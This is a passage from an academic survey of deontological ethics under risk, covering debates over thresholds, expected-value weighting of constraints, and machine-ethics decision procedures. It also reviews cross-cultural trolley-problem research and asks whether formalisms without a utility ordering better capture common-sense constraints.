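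An absolutist could try to keep the principle by counting all the risks a person takes against a single threshold. You could then shoot either skier only if you spared the other. The "whether or not" clauses would not be met, so the principle wouldn't imply that you may shoot both. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts convict only if the defendant's chance of being innocent is below one in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5% threshold. A million convictions close to that limit would still include about 50 innocent people. If each juror had a separate allowance of risk instead, the proof needed to convict would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

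### Replies on behalf of absolutism

One reply limits the ban to intentional killing. The driver on her way to the shops doesn't intend to kill anyone, so even a complete ban would let her drive. But you shoot the skiers intentionally and are unsure only whether they are innocent. You could reply that you never intended to kill *innocent* people, but Huemer points out that the same defence would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, since the plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were a soldier.

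Two years after Jackson and Smith's paper, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers isn't a further person with rights. Each skier can object to being shot if he is too likely to be innocent. Shooting the second skier doesn't make the first more likely to be innocent, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, with one bullet or two.

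This handles the skiers well, but Huemer raises a problem for views of this kind. Suppose a soldier in a just war may not impose more than a 10% risk on any individual of being killed while innocent. He can end the war in three ways:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent, and otherwise they are all combatants.
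- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will kill a million innocent people.

Only shooting the brother exceeds the limit, so the soldier would have to destroy a city rather than shoot one man. An individualist could avoid this by asking instead how likely it is that anyone the soldier kills is innocent. For the missile, that probability is 100%. The revised rule would have to cover only intentional killing, or it would forbid driving. Even then, the soldier would have to bomb the building rather than shoot the brother, which doesn't seem much better.

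Tarsney addresses a different worry, that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help Petunia paint her house this afternoon, but you also have tickets to a big game. You believe in an absolute duty to keep promises. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Let *p* be the probability that you promised. The table gives each option's chance of reaching each level of value:

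| | At least −∞ | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help Petunia** | 1 | 1 | *p* | *p* |
| **Go to the game** | 1 | 1 − *p* | 1 − *p* | 0 |

One option *stochastically dominates* another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Helping Petunia dominates going to the game exactly when *p* is at least 0.5, so Tarsney concludes that you must help her if you probably promised. Because this comparison doesn't multiply any chance by infinity, a tiny risk of breaking a promise doesn't paralyse you.

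A 50% threshold may be fine for promises about painting, but it would let a judge punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney recognizes this problem and treats dominance as a minimum requirement, which other principles might make stricter. The threshold falls if you are unsure about the value of the alternatives. If there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable time, the threshold drops to 40%.

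Tarsney deals with the skiers by assessing each *choice* separately. Killing both with one bullet still involves two choices, because you could have killed either one alone. But if your only alternatives are to kill both or neither, you have just one choice, and its risk is too high. So you may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney finds this extremely counterintuitive but thinks that absolutists can't avoid paying some such price. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then it seems that:

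1. A thousand people may each take such a risk, to save different groups of ten.
2. One person may take all thousand risks over her lifetime.
3. She may take them all at the same moment.
4. She may do so by pressing a single button.
5. She may press it even if she can't take any of the risks separately.
6. She may press it even if she is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people.
7. She may press it even if she knows their names.

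She may therefore knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must deny. Each step looks small, and Tarsney thinks the fifth is the least implausible one to reject.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that absolutism fails if an act's own risks make it wrong whatever the alternatives are. Such a theory condemns both options when someone has to choose between two acts that exceed the threshold, even if one is less wrongful and otherwise just as good. But an absolutist can compare alternatives and still hold that no amount of good can make up for a wrong. Lee-Stronach proves that some theories of this kind meet all the conditions critics have set. One uses lexical priority, and another limits how much good can count in favour of doing wrong.

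Suppose killing an innocent person has value −10, and the competing benefits approach 0.5 without ever reaching it. Someone who maximizes expected value will then never accept a risk of 5% or more of killing an innocent person, because the expected loss is at least 0.5. Now suppose that saving ten people counts for 0.45 and saving twenty for 0.48, and that shooting each skier carries a 4% risk of killing an innocent person. Shooting one skier scores 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05, while shooting both scores 0.48 − 0.8 = −0.32. Maximizing expected value therefore requires you to shoot exactly one. The verdicts are consistent, but you let the second ten people die only because you have saved ten others.

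Lee-Stronach justifies the limit by arguing that the value of doing good partly depends on not doing wrong, an idea that goes back to Kant's claim that a good will is the condition of every other good. This could explain why the benefits of a murder count for less than other benefits, but it is less clear why the twentieth life saved should count for less than the tenth.

### Multiplying by probability

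Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If the certainty of killing an innocent person counts against an act with weight *W*, a probability *p* of killing one counts with weight *pW*. Let each life saved be worth 1 and let *W* be 100. Shooting one skier then scores 10 − 4 = 6, and shooting both scores 20 − 8 = 12. The verdicts never conflict, because the value of two independent shots is the sum of their separate values. The drawback is that you may knowingly kill one innocent person to save more than a hundred, though moderate deontologists already accept something like this.

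Lazar agrees that reasons should count in proportion to their probability, but doesn't think deontologists should borrow the usual arguments for expected utility. They can't appeal to good results in the long run, since they deny that we must always maximize good results. They may also reject the axioms of the representation theorems. In an example of Frances Kamm's, you may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment. But you may not play golf rather than keep the appointment, so permissibility is not transitive.

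Lazar has two main arguments for proportional weighting. The first is that if people could ignore any possibility less than 1% likely, a firefighter could split "the weather turns dangerous" into many precise scenarios, each below 1%, and ignore them all. Barrington (2022) discusses this problem as "partition sensitivity" in *Deontological decision theory*. Lazar also argues that if taking a larger risk is more disrespectful, we should include the disrespect in the value of the outcome and not adjust the probabilities.

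Lazar does reject the rule that one must always choose the act with the highest expected utility, because it leaves no room for options. Some reasons can *justify* an act without *requiring* it. Lazar illustrates this with three judgements about runaway trolleys:

- You may divert a trolley from ten people towards two.
- You may save your son from one trolley rather than save ten people from another.
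- You may not divert a trolley from your son towards two people.

On a single scale, these judgements are inconsistent unless the cases are very finely balanced. If saving ten people outweighs killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten people, then saving your son should outweigh killing two.

One of Lazar's rules permits an act if all the reasons for it, justifying and requiring, outweigh the requiring reasons against it. Suppose the reasons for saving ten people have a total weight of 10, of which only 3 is requiring, the reasons for saving your son have a total weight of 5, and the requiring reason against killing two people has a weight of 8. You may divert a trolley from the ten onto a side track where it will kill two, because 10 is more than 8. You may also save your son rather than the ten, because 5 is more than 3. But you may not divert the trolley onto the two to save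 your son, because 5 is less than 8. If there is a 50% chance that the side track is empty, the reason against diverting the trolley shrinks to 4, and you may divert it to save him.

The weights can differ between agents, so constraints present no special difficulty. A harder case for Lazar is the view that no number of headaches could matter more than one person's life. If a patient might survive without treatment, the headaches count in the outcomes where he survives, and together they can outweigh the small chance that he dies. Lazar thinks a more complicated theory could avoid this, but also suggests that deontologists might give up the view about headaches.

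### Keeping forbidden states apart from utilities

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses probabilities without giving prohibitions a numerical weight. It adapts a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which you imagine looking back on a decision from each way it might turn out. Suppose you can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Under this procedure you should toss the coin, because even if you lose, you can defend having taken a good chance of something much better than an apple, but if you take the apple, you can't defend having passed up that chance.

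The program receives a list of forbidden states, a separate list of utilities and the possible outcomes of each act. On a given principle, an outcome counts against its act if some outcome of an alternative does better on that principle and the alternative also had better prospects beforehand. An act's *acceptability* is the total probability of the outcomes that don't count against it. The program chooses the act with the highest acceptability.

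Kolker and colleagues tested this on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed. This would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but would misuse the other students' data. If only passing matters, the library recommends the book. If misusing data is also a forbidden state, every outcome of recommending the book counts against recommending it, so that option has an acceptability of zero. Withholding the book has an acceptability of 0.3, because only failing counts against it. The library therefore withholds the book.

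When two acts differ only in their risk of killing, the procedure correctly ranks the act with a 1% risk above the one with a 2% risk. But it doesn't reliably rank obeying a prohibition above gaining a benefit. Suppose the student would certainly pass with the book and certainly fail without it. Each act then does worse than the other on one of the two principles, so both have an acceptability of zero, and the procedure doesn't rank obeying the prohibition higher.

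The results can be worse under uncertainty. Suppose one act has a 1% risk of killing someone and no benefits, and another has a 99% risk and a small but certain benefit. If killing is a forbidden state but doesn't affect utility, the first act scores zero because it always does worse on utility. The second scores 0.01, its chance of not killing, and so ranks higher. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories can lead to a "worst of both worlds" solution. Their framework could let one theory take precedence over another, but even if the prohibition came first, someone would still have to decide how much risk of breaking it is acceptable.

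### Can a qualitative logic handle risk?

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that deontologists shouldn't multiply the wrongness of an act by its probability. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it doesn't follow that saying something that has a 10% chance of being false expresses a tenth as much disrespect. Investors multiply returns by probabilities because they want to make as much money as possible, but deontologists aren't trying to maximize or minimize anything in this way.

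On Tenenbaum's view, risk changes what kind of act a person is doing. In one example, a driver could bring food to a starving town by taking a short cut across farmland, where he wouldn't be able to see any children in front of his truck. He may not cross while children are playing there, but he should cross during the harvest, when the farmers strictly keep children out. Decision theory can give the same verdicts, but Tenenbaum explains them with separate rules, stated without using numbers. One forbids killing, another forbids endangering people except for the sake of a very significant good, and a third permits trivial risks.

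Tenenbaum also thinks that what people know affects what they can do intentionally. If you have forgotten what you promised to buy for your wife, you can't intentionally keep your promise. You should try to find out what it was. If you can't, you have no duty to buy yogurt merely because it is the most likely item, though you may owe your wife an apology. This seems closer to how people think about promises than calculating expected promise-keeping does.

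The line between trivial and serious risks is vague, and Tenenbaum thinks it should be. If firing at an attacker would seriously endanger a bystander, aiming a millimetre further from the bystander shouldn't make the shot permissible. But a series of such small changes can turn a dangerous shot into a safe one, so without some theory of vagueness this principle would rule out every shot. Small risks also add up, even in a theory that doesn't use numbers. If someone performs 100,000 acts that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of killing a person, they have almost a 10% chance of killing somebody, although each risk seems trivial.

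A logic can include rules like Tenenbaum's, with an exception for very significant goods, but it can't derive them from a ban on killing. Stit logic, for example, represents only what an act guarantees. Someone who drives to the shops guarantees neither that a person will die nor that everyone will live. If the ban only forbids her to guarantee a death, she may take any risk short of certainty, including playing Russian roulette with a stranger. Requiring her to guarantee that she kills nobody would instead forbid her to drive at all.

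An intermediate rule needs an added notion, such as "endangers", and a specification of which acts it covers. A logic could also have a symbol for "riskier than". That would be enough to favor a 1% risk over a 2% risk when nothing else is at stake, but not to settle whether saving a thousand people's sight justifies the extra 1%. In decision theory, a single weight for killing settles this and every similar question about risk, provided that it is right to multiply that weight by the probability of killing.

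## Is common-sense morality deontological?

Philosophers who reject utilitarianism often appeal to what most people think, for example that Mary may not murder one person to prevent two murders. Psychologists have tested related claims on tens of thousands of people, mostly with trolley cases. Their answers don't fit utilitarianism or strict deontology very well.

### Four features of common sense

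Philosophers ascribe at least four features to common-sense morality, including constraints, such as the ban on Mary's murder, and options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes options to favour yourself, as in the painkiller case, from options to sacrifice your own interests. For example, if you have a severe headache and a stranger has a mild one, you may give the stranger your last aspirin, even though utilitarianism requires you to take it.

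Common sense also includes special duties, which people owe to particular others, such as their children or someone they have made a promise to. Finally, it seems to include thresholds, amounts of good large enough to override a constraint. Mary's threshold, given her utilities of −10 and −1, is eleven murders prevented.

A strict deontologist, who thinks constraints are absolute, rejects thresholds but can accept the other three features. A utilitarian rejects all four as basic principles, though she may encourage parents to look after their own children if this increases total welfare. Evidence for one feature is usually not evidence for another. For example, someone could think that you may keep your painkillers and also that Mary should commit the murder.

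### Switches and footbridges

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website. Of those who read about a passenger on a runaway train, 89% said it was permissible for her to turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. Of those who read about a man on a footbridge, only 11% said he may shove a heavy man off it to stop the train and save five.

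Different people judged the two cases, but if the groups were alike, at most 11% of people would approve of both acts, so at least 78% would approve of Denise's and condemn Frank's. These people aren't applying utilitarianism, which permits both. They also don't think it is always wrong to knowingly kill an innocent person, since Denise does that too.

They could still be strict deontologists who forbid killing as a means but not as a side effect. Another pair of cases tested this more directly. In both, the agent throws a switch that saves five people and kills one, but in only one case is hitting that person the means of saving the five. When the death was a side effect, 72% accepted it, and when it was a means, 56% did. People therefore seem sensitive to the difference that the doctrine of double effect describes. But a majority accepted even the killing that the doctrine forbids, so something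 else must also make shoving the man unpopular.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, looked for such sources by changing one factor at a time. They asked 332 people to rate harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which saves five people. Three other scenarios each differ from Evan's in one respect:

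- Frank pushes the man instead of pulling a lever.
- Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar away from the five and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it.

Across 18 such pairs, people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact more harshly than harm without it. The difference was statistically significant in 17 pairs. Average ratings differed by 0.26 to 1.69 points between acts and omissions, 0.24 to 1.12 between means and side effects, and 0.10 to 1.07 between contact and no contact.

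The effect of physical contact makes it harder to infer a deontological theory from these judgments. Deontologists often distinguish acts from omissions and means from side effects, but few think that a murder is worse because the murderer touched the victim. Participants were often reluctant to endorse contact as a moral reason when they noticed that it had influenced their judgments.

### Other countries and other decades

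*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's answers to three dilemmas. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to divert a trolley from five people to one. When the side track looped back, so that the one person's body would stop the trolley from reaching the five, 72% did. Only 51% chose to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in every country. Since each person answered all three questions, at least 30% must have been willing to divert the trolley but not to push the man.

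The 51% is far above the 11% that Hauser and colleagues found, but the question asked what a man in the picture *should* do, not whether the act was permissible. The sample was also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues also mention evidence that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. It would be hard to claim that common sense firmly forbids pushing the man if about half of young people approve of pushing him.

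In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues tested 27,502 people in 45 countries to replicate earlier American experiments. People everywhere were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required personal force, meaning the agent's own muscular effort against the victim. Intention also affected judgments in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. In the West, intention mattered more when the agent also used force. The evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in the East, and in the South it depended on which dilemmas and participants were included. The main analysis excluded 80.6% of the sample, partly because many people already knew the trolley problem, but including everyone changed the results little.

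More recent studies have mostly found the familiar pattern. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found that both English and Chinese participants, 94 of each, were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. It made no detectable difference whether the people hit would die or suffer severe injuries with no lasting consequences. If people were applying a special ban on killing, we would expect them to be more reluctant when lives were at stake. *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026) reports the same pattern in three studies of 88 Venezuelan students each. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports in its subtitle a high acceptance of utilitarian solutions among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

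Some of the variation between countries may come from concern for reputation. Awad and colleagues found that people endorse sacrifice more in countries where new relationships are easy to form, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three dilemmas. Other research suggests that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. Someone might therefore refuse to push the man because refusing makes a better impression. But social pressure could also change what people really believe, and a correlation between countries can't separate the two explanations.

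Jiang and Harvey asked participants how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups thought others would be more accepting of the sacrifice than they were willing to make it. The gap was larger for the Chinese participants, perhaps because they worried more about blame from people who disagreed, though Jiang and Harvey call this explanation speculative.

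### Rules, results and reluctance to act

A person who refuses to push might care a great deal about the ban on killing or very little about saving five people. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, measured the two inclinations separately with pairs of dilemmas. In one version of each dilemma, a harmful act has the better result, so the inclinations conflict. In the other, the harm outweighs the benefit, so both inclinations count against the act.

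Their method, called process dissociation, treats a person as following the consequences with probability *U*. When the consequences don't determine the answer, the person rejects harm with probability *D*. This gives two equations:

- Rejection rate when the inclinations agree = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- Rejection rate when they conflict = (1 − *U*)*D*

Suppose someone rejects harm in 90% of the dilemmas where the inclinations agree and in 60% of those where they conflict. Then *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With this method, one number can rise without the other falling.

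In the first of the three studies, people who considered being moral important to their identity tended to score higher on both the utilitarian and deontological inclinations. In the other two, giving people an extra mental task weakened only the utilitarian inclination, and encouraging empathy strengthened only the deontological one. The method also helps explain why people with psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice someone. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway attributes this to a weaker deontological inclination rather than a stronger utilitarian one.

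Another complication is that the utilitarian choice in a trolley case usually requires action. Suppose a man is about to fall from the footbridge and his body would stop the trolley. Someone who only dislikes intervening would not grab his arm, just as they would not push him in the original case. Someone who wanted to protect him would also refuse to push, but would grab his arm.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review a model that separates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). One of its dilemmas concerns a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student. In the other two, the student will die unless she leaves quarantine to get treatment at home, which might spread the virus. The three tendencies favour different choices:

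| Proposed act | What the virus does to others | Consequences | Norm | Preference for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Kills seniors and children | act | refrain | refrain |
| Give the drug | Causes stomach cramps | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| Send her home | Causes stomach cramps | act | act | refrain |
| Send her home | Kills seniors and children | refrain | act | refrain |

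The standard trolley cases resemble only the top row, where the norm and the preference for inaction favour the same choice. In the model, a person follows the consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she follows neither, she refrains from acting with probability *I*.

Suppose Ann and Bob both have a *C* of 0.3. Ann has an *N* of 0.4 and an *I* of 0.6, while Bob has an *N* of 0 and an *I* of 0.76. In the top row, Ann acts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, and Bob with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24. Both are about 47%, so trolley cases alone wouldn't tell them apart. In the bottom row, Ann sends the student home about 45% of the time, and Bob about 17%.

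Gawronski and Ng reanalysed data from 702 Polish participants who had also answered trolley questions. A preference for inaction predicted refusal to push the man, but not refusal to pull the switch. Sensitivity to norms was also more closely related to answers about pushing than to answers about the switch. Refusing to push therefore seems to reflect both a norm and some reluctance to act. However, the measure of preference for inaction is less reliable than the measures of sensitivity to consequences and norms. When people retook the test a month later, their two inaction scores correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms.

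A preference for inaction may not even be a rival to deontology. Gawronski and Ng point out that someone might refrain from acting in all four versions because they accept the rule "first, do no harm". The model describes only patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them.

The wording of a survey question can also affect how rule-bound common sense looks. When researchers ask people what they *would do* instead of what is acceptable, the answers are less sensitive to norms and more biased towards inaction, but about as sensitive to consequences.

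### Willingness to harm and willingness to help

Utilitarianism permits harming one person to help several, but it also requires people to give strangers the same weight as themselves. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures these two parts separately, as "instrumental harm" and "impartial beneficence". Respondents rate how far they agree with general moral statements.

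Among ordinary people, the two parts were independent. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Religious people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence, while people with psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm. But the two scores were closely associated in a sample of moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers are more likely to have adopted or rejected utilitarianism as a whole.

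This makes the trolley evidence less informative than it looks. Bago and colleagues found that people's approval of sacrifices correlated with instrumental harm at 0.40 to 0.45, but with impartial beneficence at only 0.05 to 0.20. Someone who would push the man may have no interest in giving up anything of their own to help strangers. So even people who give "utilitarian" answers to trolley questions may believe in options and special duties.

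There is less direct evidence about options and special duties. Kahane and colleagues note that the median charitable donation in Britain is £168 a year. Giving 10% of a median salary of about £27,000 would mean £2,700, and strict utilitarianism might demand more. Most people evidently don't live as if they had to maximise everyone's welfare, but they might privately think they should. On special duties, *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* reports that relationships affected how wrong Chinese participants found various violations. This fits the idea that people owe more to some than to others, but a rating of wrongness doesn't settle what someone should do when a duty to a friend conflicts with the greater good.

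### From verdicts to principles

People don't always accept the story they are given. Some of Cushman and colleagues' participants assumed that a harm wouldn't happen, although the scenario stated that it would. When participants had to explain why they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, 29% of their explanations relied on facts missing from the scenarios or on a mistake such as clicking the wrong button. Cushman and colleagues suspect that people invented some of these explanations afterwards because they couldn't justify their answers. If so, which seems plausible, it is difficult to tell who really doubted the story.

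More realistic dilemmas don't fully solve this problem. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports a check of whether participants understood the three-part model's dilemmas as researchers intended. Most of the six original scenarios passed, but in one about an abduction, changing the relevant norm had no significant effect in any of eight studies.

Even people who accept the story may not know why they answer as they do. Participants adequately justified distinguishing acts from omissions 81% of the time, contact from no contact 60% of the time, and harm as a means from harm as a side effect only 32% of the time. For this last distinction, they said they were unsure how to justify their answers in 22% of cases and denied any moral difference in 17%. They might be following the doctrine of double effect without knowing it, as speakers follow rules of grammar, or they might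 be responding to something that usually accompanies harm as a means.

Several moral theories can also condemn pushing the man off the footbridge. A Kantian can object that it treats him as a mere means, and a rule-utilitarian can object that a general practice of pushing people off bridges would be harmful. Bago and colleagues therefore use "deontological" and "utilitarian" to label answers, not the principles behind them.

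The footbridge case is also a weak test for constraints, for the same reason as the Transplant case: a consequentialist can condemn pushing by treating a killing as much worse than other deaths. Researchers would have to ask about a case like Mary's instead. Even if people agreed that Mary should refrain, they might still be ranking outcomes, because an agent-relative ranking also implies that she should refrain.

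### Rules and trade-offs

The trolley results are easier to understand if common-sense morality is mixed. On this reading, people think killing is especially bad, particularly when the killer uses force or uses the victim as a means, but they also care how many people survive. Kahane and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary people resemble utilitarians or their opponents only to some degree and in some respects. They cite a study in which people who endorsed utilitarian principles in the abstract did not tend to reject deontological ones.

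Hauser and colleagues' finding implies that at least 78% of people would both approve of turning the train and condemn shoving the man. Most individuals in that sample must therefore have been sensitive to something besides the number of deaths, while also accepting that one may sometimes kill to save more people. This rules out the possibility that the overall results look mixed only because half of the population accepts every beneficial sacrifice and the other half rejects them all.

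The evidence for thresholds is weaker. Hauser's and Awad's trolley cases always set five lives against one, so they can't show whether someone who refuses to push a man to save five would push him to save five thousand. The virus dilemmas come closer to testing this, because they vary the stakes but keep the fatal drug the same. People in such studies are generally more willing to act when the benefits outweigh the harms. A constraint with a threshold would explain this, but so would giving the student's life extra weight without any constraint.

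Most people therefore don't judge acts only by total welfare, and many don't treat the ban on killing as absolute. A moderate deontology with thresholds fits both findings. So does a theory that ranks outcomes and counts killings as especially bad, and trolley experiments give little reason to prefer one to the other.

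## Does common-sense morality favour a formalism without a utility ordering?

Suppose that most people do believe in constraints, although the trolley experiments leave this open. They therefore think that Mary may not commit one murder to prevent two. This might seem to settle which kind of formalism moral philosophers should use:

1. Common-sense morality contains constraints.
2. A formalism for ethics should be able to express them.
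3. A utility ordering can't express them.
4. So a formalism without a utility ordering is better for ethics.

The third step is false if it is a claim about verdicts. Brown's theorem limits what a theory can do with one shared ranking, but a theory that gives Mary and Sally separate rankings can forbid both of them to murder.

But common sense includes reasons as well as verdicts. Most people who think Mary shouldn't murder would presumably explain this by mentioning her victim, not where an outcome falls in her ranking. Mary's utility of −10 for committing a murder represents how heavily the murder counts, but not why it counts.

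Consequentializers have tried to include the reasons behind constraints in their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard argues that your reason not to kill comes from the sixth person's value, and so not from your reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. The Encyclopedia replies that it might come from both. The person's value in himself would explain why you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means, which would in turn explain why killing him is wrong. This theory is coherent, but its ranking of outcomes includes only the preference, not the value that explains it.

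Frances Kamm's explanation of constraints is even harder to capture in a ranking of outcomes. She thinks people are inviolable, meaning that their moral status makes it impermissible to violate them. As S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, we can affect whether someone suffers a violation, but not whether that person is inviolable. Inviolability is therefore the same in every outcome and can't make one outcome rank above another. A ranking can penalize violations, but that isn't the same as valuing inviolability.

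### Which properties matter, and how much

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) propose a formalism that records a theory's explanations along with its verdicts. A user specifies which properties of the options matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let N(*x*, *K*) be the set of properties that matter about option *x* in context *K*. Then *x* is permissible if and only if N(*x*, *K*) outweighs or ties with N(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

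Their example of a constraint comes from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if Jim, a passer-by, kills the other one. On one theory, the only property that matters is the number of deaths, so Jim should accept. On a deontological theory, it also matters whether the option involves a killing *by the person who is choosing*, and any option with this property ranks below any option without it. Jim should then refuse. If the captain is choosing, killing the ten has this property, so he may not do it.

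The same approach works for Mary and Sally. The outcome in which Mary murders someone has the property "the chooser commits murder" when Mary is choosing, but not when Sally is. One rule therefore forbids both women to murder, and neither needs her own ranking. The theory can even allow for dilemmas. Dietrich and List stipulate that an option in which the chooser kills doesn't outweigh or tie with anything, including itself, so if every available option is of this kind, nothing is permissible.

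Some everyday rules can't be represented by a single ranking of options, even when there is only one agent. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest slice of cake. From a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take either of the smaller two. But if the big slice is gone, the medium one is the biggest, so she must take the small one. A ranking would have to put the medium and small slices level to fit the first case, and the small slice higher to fit the second. On Dietrich and List's approach, what matters is whether taking a slice is polite, which depends on the other slices available.

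Someone who prefers rankings could reply that "the medium slice when there is a bigger one" and "the medium slice when there isn't" are different options. Dietrich and List show that this reply always works if we build the whole context into the description of each option. But the resulting ranking is just a cumbersome list of the theory's verdicts, as a new ranking for every situation would be.

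Their own formalism faces a similar danger. If any property can matter, including "being this option in this context", it can represent every possible set of verdicts, and the "explanations" are equally empty. They therefore recommend limiting the properties to those that could plausibly make an act right or wrong. This seems sensible, but the formalism doesn't determine which properties those are.

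It also doesn't do without an ordering. In a case inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, there are three ways to help people:

| Option | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Many people would choose the second option over the first and the third over the second, because total welfare is greater. But they would choose the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare other people a very slight impairment. These choices form a cycle, so no transitive ranking of the three options matches them.

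Dietrich and List treat disrespect as a property that helping the billions has only when curing the terminal illness is also possible. They rank every option without this property above every option with it, and use total welfare to rank the options within each group. This ordering is transitive, gives all three verdicts, and favours saving the 10,000 when all three options are available. A theory can therefore need an ordering of *reasons* even though no ordering of options fits it. So moving from verdicts to reasons only partly helps the third step of the argument, because it gives us grounds to reject some orderings but not orderings altogether.

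### Are theories with the same verdicts the same theory?

All this assumes that a formalism can match a theory's verdicts and still miss something important. Dietrich and List think it can, and they compare moral theories to scientific theories that predict the same observations but explain them differently. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely agree about what to do, as if their supporters were climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he is right, the theories still give different reasons for the verdicts they share.

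However, some differences between explanations look trivial. Dietrich and List give two versions of ethical egoism. In one, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is choosing. In the other, the same property matters whoever is choosing, namely the chooser's own welfare. The two versions always give the same verdicts, and it is hard to see what their supporters could disagree about.

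Dreier thinks that moral theories generally are only notational variants of their consequentialist counterparts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes his example of two people who both value equality. One follows John Rawls in thinking that equality helps make an act right but isn't itself a good feature of outcomes. The other thinks that equality is a good feature of outcomes and *therefore* helps make an act right. Dreier says they would soon realize that they don't disagree. Following Philippa Foot, he suspects that we have no concept of a good outcome apart from our concept of what we should choose. If so, people who agree about every choice have nothing left to disagree about, and a ranking that matches common-sense verdicts leaves out nothing important.

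S. Andrew Schroeder replies that many deontologists do have a separate idea of goodness. Robert Nozick described a theory on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings, but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and one being's gain can make up for another's loss, while the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts this theory therefore has a good reason to call happiness "goodness" and treat the constraint as something else.

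Possibilists about the wedding invitation also separate what is best from what we ought to do. They think the man ought to accept, although accepting would turn out worse than declining. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a case with the same structure to argue against Dreier.

The Encyclopedia uses another example to show how theories can differ about what ultimately makes acts right. Some theologians have held that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills us to maximize happiness. They agree with utilitarians about every act. But if they became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, they would have to conclude that this was right, whereas utilitarians would not. The example also suggests that people who accept the same verdicts can be disposed to revise them differently. This matters if a formalism is meant for moral reasoning and not only for storing conclusions.

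Even if Dreier were right, his view wouldn't favour utility functions. He accepts that we can also rewrite every plausible theory in deontological terms. He prefers the consequentialist form because he thinks it is more useful for comparing theories.

### The costs of convenience

S. Andrew Schroeder thinks people in several fields have accepted this kind of convenience too readily. A formalism that can represent an idea may still make people less likely to think of it.

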